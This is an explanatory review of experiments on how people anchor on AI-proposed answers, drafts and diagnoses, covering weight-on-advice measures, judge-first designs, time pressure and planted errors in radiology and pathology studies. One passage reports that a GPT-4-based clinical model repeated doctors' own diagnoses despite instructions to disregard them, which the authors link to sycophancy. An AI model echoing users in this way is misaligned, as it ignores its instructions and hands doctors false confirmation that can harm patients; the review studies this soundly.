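# How AI-Proposed Answers, Drafts and Plans Anchor Human Decisions: The Experimental Evidence

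## What anchoring on an AI proposal is and how studies measure it

Anchoring is the shift in a person's judgment toward a value or option they saw first, compared with the judgment they would have made without it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems propose an answer, a text or a plan of action, which an approver then accepts, edits or rejects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes AI in medicine as decision support that leaves the doctor responsible for the diagnosis. That arrangement works best if the doctor can still judge independently after reading the proposal.

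Suppose a hospital uses an AI to draft treatment plans. An older patient with a weak heart needs fluid through a drip, and the draft sets the rate at 80 millilitres an hour. The doctor on duty would have written 40 if she had started from an empty form. She reads the draft, finds 80 rather high, changes it to 56 and signs. Although she corrected the draft, the patient gets 40% more fluid than she would have ordered by herself. Nobody who reads the chart later can tell, because she never wrote down the 40.

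### Where the idea comes from

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

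Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, explains that the anchor comes from a spinning wheel so that people have no reason to treat it as a hint. If someone asks whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75, the listener may suppose that the speaker had a reason for choosing 75. The wheel's number is random, so any influence it has on the answer is a mistake.

Anchoring is one of the larger effects in judgment research. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a difference of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correcting for extensive publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent for numbers that people merely happened to see. An AI's draft differs from those numbers because the approver has to consider it.

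Anchoring has two main explanations. The first is insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the anchor in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is at the near edge of the plausible range. The second is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, explain that comparing the target with the anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and people then base their estimate on that information. Our doctor, considering whether 80 could be right, would think of the patient's dry mouth before she thought of the heart.

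Neither explanation has held up well. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the main findings behind selective recall. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. The anchoring effect was inconsistent or absent in the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, so results about free numerical estimates may not apply to an approver who only clicks "accept" or "reject".

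### Other reasons to follow a draft

A colleague who would also have written 40 might sign the draft at 80 without changing it. Anchoring could explain this, but so could automation bias, the default effect, a good argument in the draft, or a sensible decision to trust a good adviser, and we can't tell these apart from the signed form alone.

An experimenter could test whether the doctor was anchoring by replacing the AI's figure with one the doctor knows is worthless. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments of this type. People moved towards advice that had been introduced as useless, even after the researchers controlled for any deliberate use of it. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same number to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the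 arbitrary number less weight, but it still shifted their answers. Their confidence was related to how much they used the number only when it came as advice, which suggests that the arbitrary number shifted their answers even though they did not treat it as information.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing what it left out, because the output came from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with discounting of contrary information. In the example, the chart contains a note about the patient's heart, and the doctor passes over it because she assumes the system has taken it into account. A study could test this by attributing the same draft to a human colleague. If doctors then catch the error, the machine label was responsible for their missing it. Hütter and Fiedler varied whether advice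 came from a human or a computer and saw no difference, but they used simple estimation tasks that are very different from clinical work. Unlike a pull towards a number, automation bias also covers omissions, such as when the doctor fails to order a blood test that the draft didn't list.

The default effect is the tendency to keep an option that takes effect unless one changes it. Here the form already has 80 in the box, and signing it is less work than retyping the figure. To test for this effect, a study can show the same 80 in a note beside an empty box, so that every doctor has to enter a figure. If the doctors go back to 40, the pre-filled box caused the shift.

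The draft may have given a reason, such as a low blood pressure reading that the doctor had overlooked. If that reason changed her mind, she should go back to 40 when the experimenter removes it and leaves the number, and she should still move upwards when she gets the reason without the number.

Sensible reliance is the hardest to separate from anchoring, because people should give a good adviser's answer some weight. A doctor who relies on the AI sensibly shows discrimination, which means following it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. People can show both discrimination and anchoring. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested relied less on the AI when its estimates were poor, but they still relied on it.

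Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put the line between reliance and bias into a formula. A rational person choosing between two answers multiplies the odds she held at the start by the odds from the facts of the case and by the odds from the AI's output. Anchoring enters as an exponent on the AI's part (the model has exponents on the other terms too, for other biases):

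final odds = prior odds × odds from the facts × (odds from the AI's output)^β

When β = 1, the person gives the AI the weight its record supports, and anchoring means that β is above 1. For example, if an AI is right four times in five, the odds that its answer is correct are 4 to 1, but a person with β = 2 treats them as 16 to 1.

How much weight a person should give an AI's answer depends on what they have reason to believe about the AI. In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, online workers saw an AI's predictions while predicting whether students would pass a class. Collins objects that the experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and picked training examples to match, whereas only 58% of its predictions were correct in the first experiment's test. If the AI errs equally in both directions, its prediction should multiply a worker's odds for the predicted outcome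 by about 5.7 at 85% accuracy, but by only about 1.4 at 58%. A worker who believed the instructions would therefore look badly anchored when judged by the true accuracy, even if their answers were quite reasonable given the stated accuracy. This is a fair objection to calling the workers biased, but it does not apply to the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, who told people that the advice was useless.

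Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring as one facet of automation bias, and Rastogi and colleagues note that others have studied it under that name. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives "automation bias" as another name for algorithm appreciation, the tendency to rely more on a forecast from an algorithm than on an equivalent one from a human. By that definition, a person can show automation bias while following correct advice. It is therefore safer to rely on what a study measured than on what it called the result.

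### The measures

For numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice. It is the share of the distance from a person's own first estimate to the AI's estimate that the final answer covers:

w = (final − own first estimate) / (AI estimate − own first estimate)

For the doctor with the drip, the weight is (56 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 16/40 = 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure. Her final answer is therefore a weighted average of her first estimate and the AI's figure, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56.

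A weight of 0.4 does not by itself show a bias. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that a person who combines her own view with advice consistently will give the advice a weight of w = r / (1 + r), where r is how precise she thinks the advice is relative to her own view. A weight of 0.4 corresponds to r = 0.67, so the doctor acts as if the AI were two-thirds as precise as she is, which may be correct. According to the literature that Rosbach and colleagues review, a weight of about one half is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, but people on average give outside advice only about 0.3. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) likewise found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. How much reliance is justified in a given case depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are.

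The ratio is undefined when the AI's figure equals the person's initial estimate, and unstable when the two are close. Someone who starts at 78, sees 80 and settles on 82 gets a weight of 2 for a change of four points. The ratio can also be negative if a person distrusts the advice and moves the other way. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. Another version divides the size of the person's shift by that shift plus the remaining distance to the AI's figure. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the shift. A doctor who begins at 40, sees 80 and drops to 30 has a weight of −0.25 on the ordinary formula and +0.17 on this one, as if she had moved toward the AI's figure.

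Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used a regression. Their 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In the regression predicting the second estimate, the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

A high weight does no harm when the AI is right, so many studies also report how much accuracy people lose when it is wrong. This is the share of cases people get right alone minus the share of the same cases they get right after seeing a wrong proposal. If doctors get 80% of a set of cases right alone and 60% with a wrong draft, the loss is 20 percentage points. Some researchers count reversals instead. In the pathology study, experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or 7%. An estimate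 counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. In another 29, the experts went from wrong to right with the AI. The 560 include all the images where the AI was right and no harmful reversal was possible, so the rate among cases where one was possible must be higher than 7%. But nobody made the second estimate without the AI, and experts can judge the same image differently two weeks later, which could explain some of the 38 reversals.

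Texts and plans often have no number to compare and no single right answer, so studies can instead use the unedited approval rate, the share of AI drafts that people accept without changes. This rate is easy to collect because the software already records it. When an AI helps people write about a contested question, researchers measure the opinion shift, which is how much a biased AI changes the views people state afterwards. They might ask one group to write with an assistant that favours a policy and another with an assistant that opposes it, then compare the two groups' support for the policy. A difference shows that the assistants influenced people's stated views, but not whether their arguments or only their wording did so.

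### The missing unaided judgment

Suppose two doctors each sign 90 out of 100 AI drafts unchanged. The first would have written the same plan in all 90 cases. The second would have done so in only 50, and in the other 40 she accepted the draft instead of the different plan she would have written. Their unedited approval rates are identical, even though the AI changed only the second doctor's decisions. Agreement with an AI therefore doesn't show how much it influenced a person unless we know what that person would have decided alone. We also need to know this to estimate the AI's leverage, which is how far it can move the approved outcome by choosing what to propose.

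*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a decision is either right or wrong, reliance is visible only if the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

| Own answer | AI's proposal | Final answer | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | gave up a right answer |
| right | wrong | right | kept a right answer |
| wrong | right | right | accepted a correction |
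| wrong | right | wrong | turned down a correction |
| right | right | right | nothing about reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | nothing about reliance |

Unless a study records people's answers before they see the AI's, researchers can't distinguish a person who gave up a right answer from one who would have been wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used a scheme that counts both people as over-relying on the AI.

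Researchers have three ways to find out what people would have decided without the AI. One is a control group, in which other people decide the same cases without any AI. According to Collins, the control group in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment was more accurate than every group with AI help when the AI was wrong, but markedly less accurate when the AI was right, so the help made little difference overall. The main advantage of a control group is that it doesn't change the approver's normal routine. But it yields only averages, so if half the doctors move towards the AI's draft and the other half move away from it, the average may not change.

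In a judge-first order, people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists who study advice have long used this method, which they call the "judge-advisor system", and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind. It gives an unaided answer for each person and each case, which is needed to calculate the weight on advice. But an approver at work usually sees the draft first, whereas a participant in the experiment has already committed to an answer and may defend it. The measured weight could then be lower than the influence of a draft that arrives before the person has thought about the case. Inkpen and colleagues used a looser form, in which volunteers labelled video clips of blood vessels first without an AI and then with one. This let them measure each person's unaided skill, and they found that people about as accurate as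 the AI varied most in whether its help improved or harmed their work.

A planted error is a wrong AI output that experimenters insert to see whether people follow it. Rastogi and colleagues reversed eight of the AI's predictions in a test of 36. The method works best with an error that a competent person would hardly ever make unprompted, such as a tenfold overdose, because anyone who makes it probably took it from the AI. People get pass-or-fail predictions wrong fairly often on their own, so experimenters who plant errors in those need a control group to measure how often.

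## Experiments that change when people see the AI's answer

Experimenters can isolate anchoring by keeping the AI's answer the same and changing only when people see it. Suppose half of the doctors in the drip example read the draft of 80 along with the chart, while the other half write down their own figure before reading the draft. Both groups end up with the same chart and draft, so a doctor who weighed the evidence consistently would settle on the same figure either way. If the doctors who saw the draft from the start prescribe more fluid, the quality of the advice can't explain the difference.

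A gap like this means that at least one of the two orders makes people's answers worse, but it doesn't show which. The doctors who read the draft first may have stayed too close to 80, or the doctors who wrote 40 may have stayed too close to 40. Researchers can only tell which happened by checking which group came nearer to the right answer, and that result depends partly on how good the AI is.

### Before or after a first opinion

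In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

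The AI-first radiologists marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the judge-first group. For unflagged findings, the rates were 7% in the AI-first group and 8% in the judge-first group. The six-point gap on flagged findings is modest, and the evidence for it is weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07 from 19 people.

The red triangles allow a sharper test, because scores of 59% and 61% carry almost the same information but only the higher one came with a triangle. The radiologists could read both numbers. The AI-first group marked 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the judge-first group, the shares were 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a model to findings at all scores and estimated a jump at the threshold of 24 percentage points for the AI-first group and 11 for the judge-first group. The difference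 is hard to explain as a sensible use of information, because the triangle added so little to the score.

Seeing the AI's answer first increased agreement with it mainly on findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first marked 76% of the flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. For critical findings, the shares were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

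Following the AI more closely did not clearly help or harm the diagnoses. Measured against the majority view of 10 to 13 experts, the AI was right on 94% of findings, the AI-first group on 91% and the judge-first group on 90%. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, the AI-first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These gaps are small given the size of the groups. A later decision-theoretic re-analysis examines how much reliance on the AI would have been justified. The AI-first radiologists also agreed more with one another. This may make a colleague's second reading less useful as a check, because both readers could have taken the same error from the AI.

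*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing the AI's answer before and after giving one's own, among 70 US doctors who diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. The doctors used a version of the language model GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

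Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first doctors an average of 85% and the judge-first doctors 82%, up from the 75% the judge-first doctors had scored before seeing the AI's response. The order made no clear difference to overall accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups runs from 1.7 points in favour of the judge-first group to 7.6 points in favour of the AI-first group. The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more.

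The AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher than the judge-first doctors on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer a doctor would act on, with an interval from about 1 to 16 points. The model alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so staying close to it would usually have improved an answer. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so their results don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The displays also differed, because the judge-first doctors automatically got a table comparing their reasoning with the model's, while the AI-first doctors saw it only if they asked.

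The doctors' answers also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues drew 29 cases from each group and counted how often the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the judge-first cases, where the doctor's answer was already in the conversation. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The model sometimes followed the doctor's answer despite instructions to disregard it. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

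A doctor who hears her own diagnosis repeated by the AI may mistake it for independent confirmation. Software could prevent this by hiding her answer from the model until the model has produced its own. The finding also makes the groups harder to compare, because they received different advice.

The third comparison concerns ideas, which have no single right answer. In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some participants saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 in the first round, some saw them only in the second, and a control group never saw them. The suggestions were labeled either "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others". The researchers used software to measure how far each final text was in meaning from the AI's suggestions, with lower numbers for closer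 texts.

Fan and colleagues conclude that early suggestions anchor people more strongly than late ones, but their data support this only weakly. The average distance was 0.84 in the control group and 0.59 among people who saw labelled suggestions early. It was 0.61 across everyone who saw labelled suggestions, early or late, so the late group must have averaged about 0.63. Timing therefore made a difference of about 0.04 among these participants. Labelling made a much larger difference, since people who saw unlabelled suggestions averaged 0.73.

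When the suggestions arrived in the second round, the late groups' texts moved towards them by as much as 0.23. A round of unaided work did little to keep people's final texts away from the AI's. On the study's own measure, the writers were converging on the AI's ideas, although Fan and colleagues describe the change as a "pivot" that encourages divergent thinking. Expert raters did judge the early labelled group's texts more creative than the control group's, with averages of 6.01 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

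### More time with the AI's answer in view

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, giving them more time should help even when the AI's answer is on screen from the start. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in the student-prediction task. In their first experiment, 47 online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. For the eight students whose AI predictions the researchers had reversed, workers disagreed with the AI 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second, but the true effect could be very small, since the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

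The second experiment had 479 workers, ten times as many as the first. Extra time alone did little. The workers saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked, such as weekly hours of study, so they sometimes had good reason to overrule it. One group always had about 18 seconds with the AI's prediction, and a second had either 10 or 25 seconds at random. A third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. A fourth had the same schedule and also saw a label with the AI's confidence. The control group had 25 seconds and no AI.

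When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, workers without the AI got 61.8% of cases right. Accuracy was about 36% in the groups whose time per case was steady or random, and reserving 25 seconds for these cases raised it only to 37.5%. Adding the confidence label raised it to 43.8%, still 18 points below the workers without the AI. No group had the label without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether time contributed to that improvement. The weak result for time alone fits the studies by Röseler and colleagues, who found that time had no effect on ordinary anchoring.

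Rosbach and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by hurrying their 28 pathology professionals. In each round, half of the tissue images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers fitted separate regressions for the two conditions:

| Condition | Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

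The first row shows that when the AI gave two images the same percentage of tumour cells but an expert's earlier estimate was ten points higher for one of them, her second estimate for that image tended to be 5.7 points higher. When her earlier estimates were the same but the AI's estimate was ten points higher for one image, her second estimate for it tended to be 4.1 points higher. With the countdown, the two figures were 5.0 and 4.8, so the AI's estimate had almost as much weight as her own earlier one.

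The weight on advice, measured without regard to direction, also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the mistaken estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates.

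The unaided round always came first, so this study varied time pressure, not order. Changes in the experts' own judgments between rounds also make the weights harder to interpret, as they do the count of reversals. The AI's figure is related to the true percentage the expert is trying to judge, so her second estimate could partly follow that figure even if she ignored it. Hurried estimates are probably noisier, which would lower the weight on the earlier estimate and could raise the weight on the AI's even if anchoring were no stronger.

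### Interfaces that make people think first

People given extra time may not use it to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt a quick decision and push people to reason about it. For each photographed meal, 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates.

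The study tested three forcing designs. In the first, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI to "process" the image. In the third, they saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button. Two simpler designs showed the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a note when the AI was uncertain. A control condition had no AI.

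| Measure | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Three designs that forced people to think cut the share who followed a wrong AI answer from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs were still far less accurate than people working alone, who got 49% right. Across all meals, the designs did no better than showing the AI's answer at once. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study supports forced thinking in general more than it supports having people judge before they see the AI's answer.

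Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy mental effort, and report that those who enjoy it gained more. When the AI was wrong, these participants went from 2% to 11% correct on the complete task, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. On finding the right ingredient alone, the gains were similar, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% for the rest. The difference between the groups therefore depends on using the harder measure, the complete task, which almost everyone failed when the AI was wrong.

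### Practice without the AI, and errors that outlast it

In a judge-first order, people answer every case unaided before they see the AI's answer. It would take less work to let them practise without the AI and then switch it on. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, expected that such practice might protect people from the AI's mistakes, and tested this in the last of three experiments.

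In all three experiments, participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant diseased and mostly light cells meant healthy, and the other half had the reverse. The AI classified every mixture correctly except samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. Those samples were harder than the others, but people without the AI rarely misclassified them.

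The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, showed that people followed the AI's error. Students who saw its label misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. In the second experiment, 199 online participants sorted 60 samples with or without the AI, then all sorted 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people sorted 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table gives the error rates on the critical samples.

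| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Practicing without the AI first did not visibly reduce errors once people had it. People who had sorted these samples almost perfectly made errors on 37% of them after the AI was introduced, the same rate as people who had the AI from the start. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, which means that many kept following it despite knowing it could be wrong.

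The errors also continued after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, people who had used it still made more than three times as many errors on the critical samples as those who never had. When given five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer, they sorted 2.9 in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

This is no longer anchoring in the usual sense, because no label is left on the screen. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying attention again, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The errors on evenly mixed samples support the second explanation, as does the third experiment, where the error rate did not fall significantly after the AI was switched off. Both phases took place in one sitting, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

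If people start making an AI's errors themselves, asking them to answer first becomes less useful over time. A doctor who has read a system's drafts for a year may make a mistake the system often makes before she opens its next draft. Her first answer would look like an independent judgment, and researchers who used it as a baseline would underestimate the AI's influence.

### What a judge-first order buys and what it costs

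The main benefit of having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer is that it records an opinion the AI's draft for that case has not influenced. The main worry is that people then defend that opinion. The radiologists at Mars who judged first rarely changed their answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560, and about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI.

Those revisions also allow a rough estimate of how much the order mattered. The AI flagged 11% of findings, so the eight radiologists gave about 1,160 answers on flagged findings. In 47 of these, the radiologist added the finding after seeing the flag, which raised the share marked present from roughly 61% to 65%. The AI-first group marked 71% present. If both groups would have marked the same share unaided, the AI raised that share by about ten points when it came first and by about four when it came second. With so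 few radiologists, differences between the people in the two groups could account for part of the gap.

The doctors who worked with GPT-4 were much more willing to revise their answers. After they saw the model's response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Scores stayed the same in the other 83, often because they were already perfect. In the meal study, too, the forcing designs left people, if anything, too ready to follow the AI. So people who answer first don't always cling to their answers. The radiologists saw only scores and flags, while the doctors got written arguments for and against each diagnosis and had to decide explicitly whether to keep their answers. This may explain why the doctors revised more, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

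Radiologists in the judge-first group were also less likely than the others to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This matters because such a disagreement is a useful warning that either the radiologist or the AI may be wrong.

People may also like the AI less when its answer comes second. Radiologists who judged first rated its advice as less useful, and fewer of them felt it had made them faster or more confident. In the meal study, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences were not significant. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a design's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Among the doctors, however, about 95%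 in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer added little measured time. Radiologists in both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six judge-first doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%.

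Seeing the AI's answer first probably does more harm in ordinary work than these comparisons show, because the participants had agreed to examine every case, whichever order they were in. Someone approving many drafts can sign a plausible one after a glance, and writing her own plan first would take up much of the time the draft was meant to save.

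## Diagnosis experiments in which the AI was sometimes wrong

When an AI is usually right, doctors lose little by staying close to its answer. To find out what they lose when it is wrong, experimenters include wrong AI suggestions for some cases with a known correct answer. They usually make most of the suggestions correct, so that participants have a reason to take them seriously, and don't say which ones are wrong.

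Some researchers measure how much wrong suggestions lower doctors' accuracy by having the doctors read the same cases without the AI. Others compare accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with correct ones, which usually gives a larger number. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 80% with correct suggestions and 40% with wrong ones. The first method gives a loss of 20 percentage points, and the second gives 40.

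The scoring rule can also inflate estimates of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. A BI-RADS category guides what doctors do next, but it is not a diagnosis. What looked like an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

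| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, beginners did worse than veterans, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, but even the veterans misjudged more than half of the mammograms.

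The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says they were meant to establish the system's credibility. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a radiologist who started with no idea how accurate the system was, and recognised that all ten suggestions were right, should expect the next one to be right with a probability of 11/12, or 92%. Only 70% of the next 40 were. Some of the radiologists' reliance may therefore have been a sensible response to a misleading record, much like the reliance of the online workers whom Rastogi and colleagues told that their AI was 85% accurate. Dratsch and colleagues had no group that skipped the first ten cases, so their experiment doesn't show how much the good start contributed.

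They also had no unaided readings, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A rough calculation can separate the two. Assume that a reader adopts the suggested category in a fixed share *f* of cases, whether it is right or wrong. In the other cases she gives her own answer, which is right with probability *a*. If the two sets of mammograms are equally hard, then:

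accuracy with a right suggestion = f + (1 − f) × a

accuracy with a wrong suggestion = (1 − f) × a

The difference between the two lines is *f*. For the inexperienced radiologists, *f* is 0.60 and *a* is 0.49, so they would have got about 49% right alone, and wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points. For the very experienced radiologists, *f* is 0.37 and *a* is 0.72, and the drop is about 27 points. On these assumptions, the very experienced radiologists followed the system much less often, but their accuracy fell nearly as much when it was wrong because they would have got more cases right alone. If the radiologists could partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, their unaided accuracy and their losses were both lower than these figures.

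The less experienced radiologists also showed more bias when suggestions were too high on the scale, an error that would tend to send healthy women for further tests. On the study's measure of bias, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 for these suggestions, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

### False alarms on brain scans

Very experienced radiologists did better in a study of aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and cause bleeding around the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with commercial detection software and once without, an average of 45 days apart. The scans were split into two sets, and the radiologists had the software for only one set in each session, so practice could not favour either condition,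 unlike in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues used real errors, which they found by searching the records of a practice that uses the software. They selected ten scans on which it had flagged a harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. On the other ten scans, it had correctly found aneurysms. The researchers built trust by showing the radiologists five correct examples beforehand, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images. The table shows how the radiologists judged the harmless spots that the software had flagged. Each group of three gave 30 ratings.

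| Radiologists | "Certainly no aneurysm", alone | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Recommended an MRI, alone | Recommended an MRI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false alarms made the inexperienced radiologists more suspicious and led them to recommend 12 more follow-up scans. The changes in the other two groups could be due to chance. Each group had only three radiologists, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect on experts, but it found nothing close to the steep drop in performance among the veterans who read mammograms.

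The type of task may explain the contrast. An expert can look at the spot the software marked and recognise a vessel loop. Checking a BI-RADS category is harder because the reader has to weigh the whole image to decide between neighbouring grades. Sánchez suggests that AI help works best when the output points to something a clinician can easily inspect, although no study in the review tested this directly.

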